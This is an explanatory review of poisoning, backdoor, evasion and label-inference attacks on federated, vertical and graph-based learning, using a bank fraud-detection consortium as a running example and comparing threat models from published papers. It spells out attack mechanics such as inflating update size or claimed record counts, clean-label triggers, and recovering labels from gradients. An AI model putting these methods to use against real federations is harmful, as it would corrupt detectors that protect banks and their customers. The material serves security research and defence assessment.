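# Adversarial attacks on federated and graph-based learning, and the poisoning of anomaly detectors with generative networks

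## How federated, vertical and graph models are trained, and where poisoned data enters

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party computes a result from its own records and sends out only that result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for models that learn from what people do on their phones. Organisations that are not allowed to show each other their records have since adopted the method.

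Because the records are private, whoever runs the training cannot check that they are genuine. A participant who wants the model to err can exploit this. The 2016 paper lists participants that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a real system but puts them outside its scope.

A bank, a shop and a payment company that want to predict which payments are fraudulent can divide the work in different ways, depending on how their data overlap. If each issues its own payment card and records the same fields (amount, time, place) about different payments, they can use horizontal federated learning, in which participants hold different samples with the same features. If all three have records of the same payment, the shop knows what was bought, the payment company knows the device, and the bank knows the account and later learns whether the customer reported a fraud. They then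 need vertical federated learning (VFL), in which participants hold different features of the same samples. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives a local bank and a local retailer as a typical pair, since firms from different industries have more reason to cooperate than to compete.

### One horizontal round

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$. Training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The gradient, which holds the slope of the loss for each parameter, determines the direction of each step.

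A round begins when the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the participants. In the phone setting, the server selects a random fraction of the phones each round, while with three companies, all three would normally take part. Every participant receives a complete copy of the model, so a malicious one can study it at length.

Each participant $k$ then trains its copy on its own records, repeating

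$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w^k; b)$$

for one small batch $b$ of records after another, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Here a participant can alter anything at all: the amounts, the fraud labels, the number of passes over the data, the training rule itself. The server receives nothing while this goes on.

When a participant finishes training, it sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server as its update, but it could also send parameters that did not come from training. The server's operator sees the parameters but not the records behind them, and may not know who sent them. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging does not require the source of an update, so updates could be sent over an anonymising network such as Tor. This would improve privacy but also make poisoned updates harder to trace.

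The server closes the round with a weighted average, a procedure that goes by the name of Federated Averaging or FedAvg. With all $K$ participants taking part,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of records that participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total.

In an invented example, the bank holds 60,000 records, the shop 30,000 and the payment company 10,000, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the payment company shifts its parameters by $d$, the average moves by only $0.1d$, but it can move the average by $d$ if it sends a shift of $10d$, because nothing in the formula limits the size of an update. The company could also lie about $n_k$, because the server never receives the records and so cannot count them. Claiming 900,000 records would raise its weight from 0.1 to about 0.91.

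Averaging works only because all participants start the round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values and got a bad model. When the two networks started from the same values, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either had alone. Even with a shared start, an honest update from an unusual participant can lie far from the rest, because the participants' data differ (the shop and the bank have different cardholders). Robust aggregation, the family of averaging rules that discount outlying updates, can therefore discount honest updates as well as poisoned ones.

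### One vertical round

In the vertical case, the three companies have no common model to average because their columns differ. They first identify the payments they have in common, usually by private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the matching IDs without exposing the other records. The bank then runs the training because it holds the labels. In the literature, the label holder is the active party and the others are passive parties.

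The bank picks a batch of payment IDs and sends the list round. Each company $k$ looks up its own features $x_k$ for those payments and feeds them to its bottom model, a network $f_k$ with parameters $\theta_k$ that it keeps to itself:

$$h_k = f_k(x_k; \theta_k).$$

The output $h_k$ is an embedding, a vector of numbers from which a person could not read the basket or the device. Each company sends its embedding to the bank, which sees no other company's raw features. At this step the shop can alter its features, its bottom model or the vector itself. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that altering the vector gives an attacker the most freedom, because a pixel has to stay within a valid range and an embedding has no such constraint.

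Next the bank joins the vectors end to end and applies its top model $F$, with parameters $\psi$, to get a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = F(h_1 \oplus h_2 \oplus h_3;\ \psi).$$

The bank compares $\hat{y}$ with the true label $y$ and computes the loss. The shop has no access to the top model, the labels or the other companies' vectors. Zhao and colleagues add that the bank has no obligation to say what it is predicting, so a realistic shop may not even know that the task is fraud detection. The bank is much better placed to spot suspicious vectors than the server in horizontal federated learning. It has the labels and all the embeddings for each payment, so it can check whether one company's vector fits the others', or whether it looks odd among payments with the same label.

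The bank then updates the top model and returns to each company the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial h_k$, which shows how the loss would change if that company's vector changed. The company finishes the job with the chain rule. Write $g_i$ for the gradient that came back for payment $i$, and $J_i$ for the matrix that holds the slope of each number in the company's vector for each of its own parameters. The company multiplies the two and adds up the results over the batch,

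$$\nabla_{\theta_k} \ell = \sum_i J_i^{\top} g_i,$$

and updates its bottom model. A malicious shop can distort this gradient before using it, or ignore it, and the bank will see only the embeddings that result. The shop can also mine the gradient for information. Its value depends on the label, so it can give labels away (label inference), even though, as *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) argues, the bottom model mainly extracts features and the top model does the mapping to labels.

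After training, horizontal participants each use the finished model separately. In VFL, the bank still needs a new embedding from every company for each payment it judges, so the shop controls part of the top model's input for as long as the system runs. Zhao and colleagues note that the bank would typically have to rebuild the entire system from scratch to remove a company it suspects.

Liu and colleagues describe protocols in which the companies encrypt their embeddings and the bank computes on the ciphertext. Encryption protects the shop's customers from a curious bank, but presumably also hides much of what the bank could otherwise inspect. Anyone proposing a defence that examines embeddings therefore needs to state which protocol it assumes.

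### Graphs

Payments connect accounts, and a fraud ring may show up in the connections before it shows up in any single record. A graph neural network (GNN) makes use of them. It treats accounts as nodes and payments as edges, and it computes each node's embedding from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave a simple rule for one layer. For a single node $i$ in a graph with unweighted edges it reads

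$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big).$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and the sum also includes $i$ itself so that its own features count. $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$ plus one, $W^{(l)}$ contains the layer's trainable weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The first layer takes the raw features as input. Each further layer adds information from nodes one step further away, so after two layers an account's embedding also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

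This gives an attacker a second way to change an account's embedding. Without altering the account's own records, he can add an edge to it or tamper with a nearby account. The square root in the formula also makes accounts with few counterparties easier targets. If the same new counterparty is added to an account that had two and to an account that had two hundred, its features get about seven times as much weight in the sum for the smaller account.

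Graph models can be trained in both kinds of federation. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the horizontal kind, using the example of financial institutions that each hold graphs of their own customers' transactions and want a joint model to detect anomalous customers. The round runs as before, except that the server commonly takes an unweighted average of the updates it receives. If three companies take part, each has a weight of one third regardless of how much data it reports. A company therefore can't gain influence by overstating the size of its data, but the smallest participant has more influence than it would if updates were weighted by data size.

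*Graph-Fraudster* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) attacks the vertical version, in which the participants have the same nodes and each runs a GNN over its own part of the data. The server concatenates the node embeddings and classifies the nodes. A fake transaction in the shop's graph never leaves the shop, but it changes the embedding that the shop sends to the server.

### Generative adversarial networks

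An attacker can write poisoned records by hand, or train a network to produce them. The usual tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a pair of networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police. Training pits the two against each other over one quantity:

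$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when $D$ classifies real samples as real, and the second is high when it classifies generated samples as fake. Training $D$ pushes the sum up, and training $G$ pushes the second term down. Training alternates between $k$ steps for the discriminator and one for the generator (Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$). Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty, which makes the generator's gradient almost vanish. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a stronger gradient.

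In theory, the game ends when the generated samples have the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs ½ for everything. The proof of this assumes that training adjusts the distributions directly. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof does not carry over to deep networks, where training adjusts parameters instead. A GAN can also collapse and produce nearly the same sample over and over. Poison generated by a GAN therefore may not look like real data.

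Poisoned samples that imitated real data perfectly would do no damage, so an attacker needs samples that look real but also mislead the model. *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (Chen, Zan and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the generator's loss that rewards errors in a victim model. The two aims conflict, and the attacker has to choose how much weight to give each.

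### Autoencoders

On the defending side the commonest tool in this literature is the autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The code is too short to hold everything, so training favours the regularities that most of the data share. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input. A familiar sort of payment comes back nearly intact and a strange one comes back garbled. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) spells out the assumption underneath: the training data must consist mostly of normal cases. Poisoning goes after that assumption.

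A detector needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) computes it from the mean and standard deviation of the errors on a separate validation set, after removing extreme outliers. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025) uses the 99th percentile of the errors on benign training data, so one benign training record in a hundred lies above the threshold. If new payments behave like those in the training data, a company with a million genuine payments a day would get about ten thousand false alarms daily and be strongly tempted to raise the threshold.

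Detectors that watch a process over time can ask for more than one bad reading. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, study a detector that takes the largest error across all sensors at each moment and raises an alert only if that figure exceeds the threshold $\tau$ at every moment $k$ in a window of length $W$:

$$\min_{k = t-W,\dots,t} \lVert \hat{y}_k - y_k \rVert_\infty > \tau.$$

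Here $y_k$ is the vector of sensor readings and $\hat{y}_k$ is its reconstruction. A long window suppresses alarms from short spikes, but it also lets a single moment of normal-looking readings prevent an alarm for the whole window.

In all these designs, an attacker can change which inputs the autoencoder reconstructs well by poisoning its training data, and can move the detection threshold by poisoning the data used to set it.

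### Four kinds of attack

Papers use different terms for what an attacker does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published an attack taxonomy in March 2025, partly with the stated aim of creating a common language. Four terms describe most of what attackers do.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | In the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training records or their labels | The shop marks some known frauds as genuine before it trains. |
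| Model poisoning | The update that goes to the server | The payment company trains honestly, then multiplies its change by ten. |
| Backdoor | Training, so that a chosen pattern (the trigger) later brings a chosen answer | Any payment of exactly 49.99 passes as genuine, and the model judges the rest normally. |
| Evasion | An input, after training has ended | A fraudster adds innocuous transfers to an account until the unchanged model clears it. |

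The rows can overlap. "Backdoor" describes the result of an attack, and an attacker can achieve it through the data or the model update. Judging a backdoor requires both the attack success rate and the main-task accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the intended answer. Main-task accuracy is the accuracy on clean data, which should hardly change if the backdoor is to stay hidden. A shop in VFL that tampers with its embeddings fits the first two rows poorly. It sends no model update, but the top model uses those embeddings as training data.

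Evasion is easy to confuse with poisoning when the attacker is a participant in the federation. *Graph-Fraudster*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which a dishonest lending platform, itself a full participant, adds or deletes edges in its own graph so that a customer with a poor credit rating looks sound. This is evasion because the platform acts after training has finished and does not change the model, so cleaner training data would not have prevented it.

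### Two meanings of "poisoning an anomaly detector"

The phrase covers two different attacks, and titles and abstracts do not always make clear which one a paper means.

In one case, the detector protects another model. The bank runs an anomaly filter over incoming embeddings, and the attacker tries to get poisoned embeddings past it to damage the model behind it. P-GAN, the method of Chen and colleagues, is an attack of this kind. In their set-up, the server sorts the embeddings by true label, passes them through an autoencoder and discards any whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold for that label. It then trains the top model on the rest. A successful attack makes the top model worse at its task, which in their experiments is recognising digits and objects in images.

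In the other case, the detector is the target. Suppose the bank's fraud model is an autoencoder trained on normal payments, which the bank retrains every month because habits change. An attacker can submit slightly unusual payments, then gradually more unusual ones, until the retrained model treats a real fraud as normal. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, study this attack in industrial plants, where a compromised sensor reports false values to a detector that learns from recent readings. They distinguish integrity attacks, which make the detector miss a particular intrusion, from availability attacks, which raise so many false alarms that operators can no longer use the detector. The attacker in their study wants the detector to miss an intrusion and avoids causing false alarms, which might expose him.

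The two meanings overlap when a detector screens its own training data. Kravchik and Shabtai assume that only readings that raised no alert are used for retraining, so the poison must get past their detector before it can corrupt it. The criteria for success still differ, because poison can pass a filter without making the filter any worse, whereas a corrupted detector has learned to accept the attack.

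The evidence also differs. Evidence on the detector as guard comes from image classifiers in a simulated federation of two participants and a server, and is measured by how far the classifier's performance falls with and without the filter. The two studies of the detector as victim use sensor data from single industrial systems, without federation, and assume an attacker who knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. Their early results differ. In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai reported that their detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment testbed. That December, Kravchik and colleagues, now including Biggio, described the same two types of poisoning algorithm as effective on real-world data. These results don't show whether a generated embedding can get past a bank's filter, and P-GAN's performance against such a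 filter is not evidence that a fraud detector can learn to ignore fraud.

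## Deciding what the malicious participant knows and controls

Before the bank tests whether its fraud model can withstand an attack by a dishonest shop, it has to write down what the shop wants, knows and can alter. Security researchers call this description a threat model. A federated model can hold up under one threat model and fail under another, so a test result means little to a reader who doesn't know which one the testers chose.

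### What the attacker wants

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sorts attackers' goals by three questions: whether the attacker wants an integrity violation or an availability violation, the distinction that Kravchik and Shabtai drew for detectors; whether he targets particular inputs or any input; and whether he cares which wrong answer the model gives. A shop that wants the bank to approve its own sales on stolen cards is seeking an integrity violation on particular inputs. A competitor who wants the bank to abandon the project is seeking an availability violation, and can target any payment. The third question doesn't apply here, because a fraud model with two possible answers can be wrong about each payment in only one way.

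P-GAN, the GAN-based attack of Chen and colleagues, aims at availability. The attacker looks for the smallest change $r$ that lowers the top model's performance by more than a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$\min \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad M - \tilde{M} > \alpha,$$

where $M$ is the performance after clean training and $\tilde{M}$ the performance after poisoned training.

The attacker in Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*, has the opposite attitude to accuracy. Their attack, BVG, plants a backdoor in a vertical graph model, and its objective has three terms:

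$$\min_{\Theta}\ \sum_{l} \ell\big(F(G_l), y_l\big) + \sum_{i} \ell\big(F(a(G_i, \delta)), \tau\big) + \sum_{i} \lVert \tilde{H}_i - H_i \rVert^2.$$

Here $F$ is the whole model, with parameters $\Theta$, and $G_i$ is the subgraph it uses to compute node $i$'s embedding. $a(G_i, \delta)$ is that subgraph with the trigger $\delta$ attached, and $\tau$ is the output the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean nodes, and the second trains it to output $\tau$ when the trigger is present. The third keeps the attacker's embedding with the trigger, $\tilde{H}_i$, close to the embedding without it, so that the label holder sees little difference.

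A bank that monitors accuracy on clean payments therefore has a fair chance of noticing the P-GAN attacker but not the BVG attacker.

### What six attacks assume

Attacks differ in what they assume the malicious participant knows and controls at least as much as they differ in their goals. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plants a backdoor in a vertical model through the embeddings that one participant sends. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2024) presents NA², which alters training data and then feeds misleading inputs to the trained model. The attacker in *Graph-Fraudster* (Chen and colleagues) acts only after training. Opt-GDBA (Yang and colleagues), which targets federations that classify whole graphs, is the only horizontal attack in the table.

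| Attack | Participants and share controlled | Labels or data at the start | What the attacker gets from the server | When he acts, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-GAN, Chen and colleagues | Two, plus a server with the labels; one is malicious and holds half the features | 10 to 320 labelled samples | Gradients | Training: perturbs 20% of his samples |
| VILLAIN, Bai and colleagues | One malicious participant of $K$ | One sample of the target class | Gradients; perhaps predicted labels after training | Training and test time: adds a trigger to his embeddings |
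| Graph-Fraudster, Chen and colleagues | One malicious participant among several | His own part of the graph | Other participants' contribution to the node embeddings, which he steals | Test time: perturbs his part of the graph |
| NA², Chen and colleagues | One malicious participant of $K$ | Labels of the training nodes | Predictions and gradients in training; class probabilities afterwards, for one query | Training: alters some node features. Test time: perturbs his graph data |
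| BVG, Yang and colleagues | Two by default, also three and four; one holds the labels and another is malicious | Four nodes of the target class | Gradients | Training and test time: adds a trigger to node features |
| Opt-GDBA, Yang and colleagues | 40 (20 for one small dataset); 20% malicious by default, 10% to 30% tested | His own graphs, with labels | The full global model | Every training round and test time: inserts a small subgraph |

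The two-participant set-ups in P-GAN and BVG differ in who holds the labels. In P-GAN, a separate server holds them, and each participant supplies half of every image. In BVG, one of the two participants holds them, so the attacker is that participant's only partner.

The assumptions in the column on labels deserve the most suspicion. A P-GAN attacker with 320 labels knows the labels of roughly half a percent of a training set of 50,000 to 60,000 images. Yang and colleagues suggest that a BVG attacker could buy the few labels needed. The VILLAIN attacker starts with one known sample and finds more by label inference. The NA² attacker needs the true labels of the training nodes, which most papers on vertical federated learning assume only the label holder has.

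Whether that grants the participant too much depends on the business. If the bank charges disputed payments back to the shop, the shop learns many of the fraud labels through normal business, so the usual assumption that a passive participant knows almost none of them understates what it can do. Its access to predictions also depends on the business. A shop finds out at once whether the bank approved a payment, but it would not normally see the probability behind the decision, which NA² relies on.

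The attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Chen and colleagues assume that the NA² attacker doesn't invent embeddings outright, because he would need many queries to the server to get them right. He has to change his graph data and let his own GNN compute the embedding. A VILLAIN attacker adds his trigger directly to the embedding. A filter that stops embeddings computed from odd-looking inputs may therefore never have been tested on embeddings that an attacker wrote or altered directly. An assessor who wants to cover a dishonest company, which controls its own software, should include that case. The narrower assumption is right if the concern is an employee who can load records but can't change the training code.

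In *PoiCGAN*, a GAN-based attack on image classifiers in horizontal federated learning, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and any defence built into it. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. Assuming this much knowledge is sensible and gives up little realism, because designs leak. It is harder to justify assuming that the attacker controls many participants.

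### The dispute over realistic shares

The attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed assumed control of up to 25% of participants, and the defences up to 50%. They set these figures against Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word and had about a billion installations. A quarter of those is 250 million phones. For federations of this size, they present 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning as practical shares, and they call 1% impractically high. (Even 0.01% of Gboard is 100,000 phones.)

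They also argue that only two kinds of attacker matter in practice. One can't see the model and prepares poisoned data in advance. The other sees the model and adjusts his updates as training goes on.

The team first strengthened both attacks so that the test would be fair to the attackers. The data poisoner flips labels, and the more he flips, the larger and more harmful his update becomes. Past some point a robust aggregation rule catches the update, so he flips just few enough to avoid this. The model poisoner trains the model to increase its loss on clean data, then rescales the update until it gets past the rule. With plain averaging and no defence, main-task accuracy on three benchmarks was as follows.

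| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs of objects) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with earlier papers' claims that a single compromised participant could stop plain averaging from converging. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust", which seems too strong for a model that loses ten points of accuracy when one participant in ten thousand is compromised. Their case is stronger when the server has a defence. With existing robust rules and 1% of participants compromised, either attack reduced accuracy by less than one percent in most settings. Norm-bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit $\tau$ down to that limit, protected the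 model about as well as much more complex rules.

For production systems with up to a hundred participants, such as groups of banks or hospitals, the paper's experiments showed data poisoning to be completely ineffective, even against plain averaging. The paper also argues, with weaker support, that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in these systems because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

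*Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) had four authors, two of whom worked at Google, which gave them a close view of a real deployment and also a stake in it. The paper appeared at a leading peer-reviewed security conference but did not end the practice it criticised. Opt-GDBA has eight malicious participants out of 40 by default, and the lowest share tested is 10%, or four colluding institutions. A single dishonest bank among 40 would be 2.5%. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025) motivates its attack with an experiment that has one fake participant for every five genuine ones, so the attacker controls a sixth of the federation. In PoiCGAN's base setting, eight of the 20 participants (40%) are malicious, and from round 50 onwards they train only on poisoned data.

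The number of phones an attacker would need is a slightly weaker objection if a system lets anyone enrol, because the attacker can register devices that don't exist instead of breaking into real ones, which is presumably easier. But one sixth of a billion-user system is still about 167 million fake phones, and nobody can quietly enrol a fake bank in a consortium of banks. Xie and colleagues also object that many earlier attacks need to see genuine participants' updates or data, so an attack can require unrealistic knowledge as well as an unrealistic number of participants.

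### How far the critique reaches

The experiments concern attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. Of the six attacks in the first table, only P-GAN clearly has that goal. A backdoor attacker tries to keep overall accuracy unchanged, so the figures for 0.1% and 0.01% are not evidence that backdoors fail at those shares.

The attacker's share of the participants also matters. If three companies train a horizontal model together and one is dishonest, the attacker controls a third of the federation without having compromised anybody. That is more than the 25% that looked absurd for Gboard. Suppose the server limits every update to length $\tau$ and takes an unweighted average. An attacker with a share $\rho$ of the updates can then shift the average by at most $\rho\tau$ in a round. At the 0.01% share, this limit is $0.0001\tau$ on average. For one company in three, it is $0.33\tau$, more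 than three thousand times as much.

Rules that discard outliers run out of material. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter and drops the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, where $m$ is the number of compromised participants. With two participants and $m = 1$, it drops both. With three, the server keeps only the middle value. Multi-Krum selects $c$ of the $n$ updates, preferring those that sit close to others, under the condition

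$$n - c > 2m + 2,$$

so it needs at least six participants to keep a single update when one is malicious. The finding that a limit on each participant's data works well against data poisoning also depends on the setting. Google writes the software that runs on the phones and can build the limit into it. A company in a consortium may run its own code and ignore the limit.

The argument from contracts and professional software addresses outsiders who break in. It is weaker against a company that has decided to cheat, since the professionals who maintain its software work for it. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give "competing banks" as an example of participants who don't trust each other, and Chen and colleagues describe an e-commerce platform that manipulates its data to damage a rival's recommendations. In a two-company federation, however, the victim has only one suspect, and a firm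 that could lose its licence may well decide the risk isn't worth it. This deterrent works only if the victim notices the attack.

In vertical federated learning, the dispute about what share of participants is malicious hardly arises in its original form. Yang and colleagues explain that these federations are small because the participants need nearly the same customers but different information about them, and dozens of such companies would almost never agree to cooperate at once. They therefore take two participants as the default and cite VILLAIN as a precedent. With two participants, the smallest malicious share they can assume is half. Adding a third and a fourth participant weakened BVG only slightly. The attacker can also reach more of the data, since a participant in a vertical federation supplies part of every training sample, whereas one in a horizontal federation can poison only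 its own records.

Controlling half the participants does not necessarily give an attacker half the influence. The experiments use equal splits for convenience. P-GAN cuts each image in half, and BVG divides the node features and the edges evenly. Chen and colleagues also varied the attacker's share of the CIFAR-10 images, from 4 to 28 of the 32 rows of pixels. In a real federation, the shop's data might carry most of the signal about fraud or very little of it. The bank could estimate this by training once with the shop's embeddings and once without, then comparing the accuracy.

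An attacker can manipulate even that number. In the first stage of NA², the attacker alters his training data so that the server's model will rely on him more, because participants with a high contribution can mislead the model more easily. A participant with a high measured contribution may therefore have valuable data or may have prepared an attack. The bank would do better to measure contributions on data from a period that it has other reasons to trust.

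### Systems in use

Researchers name several organisations that have adopted federated learning, though mostly for other tasks. In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues listed Gboard, Apple's Siri for speech recognition, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk. Bai and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, write that WeBank backs FedAI, an open-source project that covers horizontal and vertical training. They cite credit evaluation and online advertising as real uses of vertical training. For graphs, Yang and colleagues write that Alibaba and Amazon have deployed and published frameworks for federated training. Chen and colleagues list financial fraud detection as a practical task for vertical graph learning.

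Of the deployments named, credit risk is the closest to fraud detection. However, these are researchers' remarks about other people's systems, and a published framework is not a fraud or intrusion detector in use. The remarks also omit most of what a threat model needs, such as how many companies take part and what the server sends back to them. Shejwalkar and colleagues do give one useful detail, writing in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice.

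The attack papers don't show whether anyone has poisoned a working system, because their experiments use benchmark datasets. VILLAIN's datasets include two financial ones, on bank marketing and consumer credit, and one of Opt-GDBA's six consists of Bitcoin graphs, but in each case the researchers simulated every participant. Evidence that a particular federation had been poisoned would have to come from its operator's incident records, and an attack as stealthy as BVG might not appear in them.

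## Backdoors in vertical federated learning by participants who hold no labels

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training records of any class and changes their labels to the one he wants. The shop can't do this to the bank's fraud model, because the bank holds the labels. Bai and colleagues, who designed VILLAIN, point out that this leaves only a clean-label attack, in which the shop adds the trigger to records that already have the label it wants and the top model learns to associate the two. Adding the trigger to other records doesn't help, so the shop must first find out which records belong to its target class.

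How much the lack of labels hinders an attacker depends on the target class. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the shop wants its frauds to pass as genuine, it can pick payments at random, because 99.9% of them will be genuine. A company that wants the model to block good payments has to find the rare frauds. The most common class may also be easier to target for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that on a satellite-image dataset almost every attack did best when it aimed at the largest class. Most of the experiments below use image datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so a random pick is right one time in ten.

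### Inferring the labels

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, describe three ways to get at the labels. The simplest works only when the label holder has no top model. In such a system each bottom model outputs one score per class, and the label holder adds up the participants' scores and converts the totals $s_j$ into probabilities $p_j$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that comes back for class $j$ is

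$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is the true class,} \\ p_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the one negative entry identifies the label. This method recovered every training label in all six datasets tested.

A top model prevents this leak, because the returned gradient then refers to the coordinates of an embedding rather than to classes. The second attack, model completion, works even with a top model. The attacker behaves honestly until training ends. By then, the label holder's gradients have trained his bottom model to produce embeddings that separate the classes fairly well. He adds a small untrained classifier on top and trains the whole network on a handful of labelled records and his own unlabelled ones, assigning provisional labels to the latter. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could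 buy the few labels it needs from its own employees.

The attacker knew the labels of 40 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and saw only half of each image, but inferred 80.2% of the labels correctly. The same procedure with an untrained bottom model was 17.0% accurate, so most of the attacker's knowledge of the labels comes from the joint training.

In the third attack he also cheats during training, so that the top model comes to rely on him more. For each parameter of his bottom model he compares the new step $v$ with the previous one, $v_{\text{last}}$, and then takes the previous step multiplied by

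$$r = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{last}}},$$

where $\gamma$ was 1 in the experiments and fixed bounds keep $r$ from running away. Steps that keep going in one direction grow. A change of direction suggests that he has overshot, and the step shrinks. His bottom model learns faster than the others, and its embeddings become more useful to the top model and to him.

| Dataset | Known labels | Model completion | With cheating in training | The same, on new records |
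|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 40 | 80.2% | 84.8% | 63.4% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 40 | 72.1% | 78.2% | 60.0% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 100 | 68.3% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Breast tissue images (F1 score) | 70 | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.767 |

Criteo is the most similar of these datasets to payment records. Because it has only two classes, an attacker who infers labels correctly 69% of the time has learned much less than the CIFAR-10 figure might suggest, although the joint model itself reached only 71.3%. A backdoor requires only some records of the target class, so the attacker could use just those whose labels he is surest of. Adding participants also weakens the attack. On the tissue images, the F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants and fell to about 0.60 with ten.

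Fu and colleagues tested four defences that make the gradients less precise or remove some of them. Some hindered the attack that uses the gradient's sign, but none was effective against the model completion attack.

### Label replacement

Encrypting the messages doesn't solve the problem either, at least in systems without a top model. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) study a protocol in which the participants exchange only ciphertext and a trusted third party decrypts the gradients. A participant then sees only one gradient for each batch of records, not one for each record.

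For the last layer of his own network the attacker can write this gradient as

$$Q = UA.$$

$Q$ is the batch gradient the attacker receives, and $A$ holds the inputs to that layer for each record, which he computes himself. $U$ holds the unknown gradients for each record and class, whose signs reveal the labels. If the batch has no more records than the rank of $A$, he can solve for $U$ exactly. For larger batches, he guesses the labels and the other party's outputs, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guesses until it matches the real one. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 97.7% of the labels in batches of 128 and 89.3% in batches of 2,048, without using any known labels.

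Once the attacker knows the labels, he can replace them. He subtracts 1 from the gradient entry for the target class and adds 1 to the entry for the true class, which gives him the gradient he would have received if the record had the target label. Homomorphic encryption allows addition on encrypted numbers, so he can do this without decrypting anything.

Liu and colleagues also give a version that skips label inference and needs only a few known records of the target class (one in principle, ten in their experiments). For every record $i$ with the trigger, the attacker picks a known target record $j$ and sends the output for $j$ instead. When the gradients return, he updates his bottom model on record $i$ with the gradient for $j$, multiplied by an amplification factor $\gamma$. His model learns to associate the trigger with the target class. He can also send random numbers for the poisoned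 records, to keep the label holder's model from learning a useful link between those outputs and the records' true labels.

The backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered records in some settings. Too large a $\gamma$ ruined the main task, and the team chose a value of 10.

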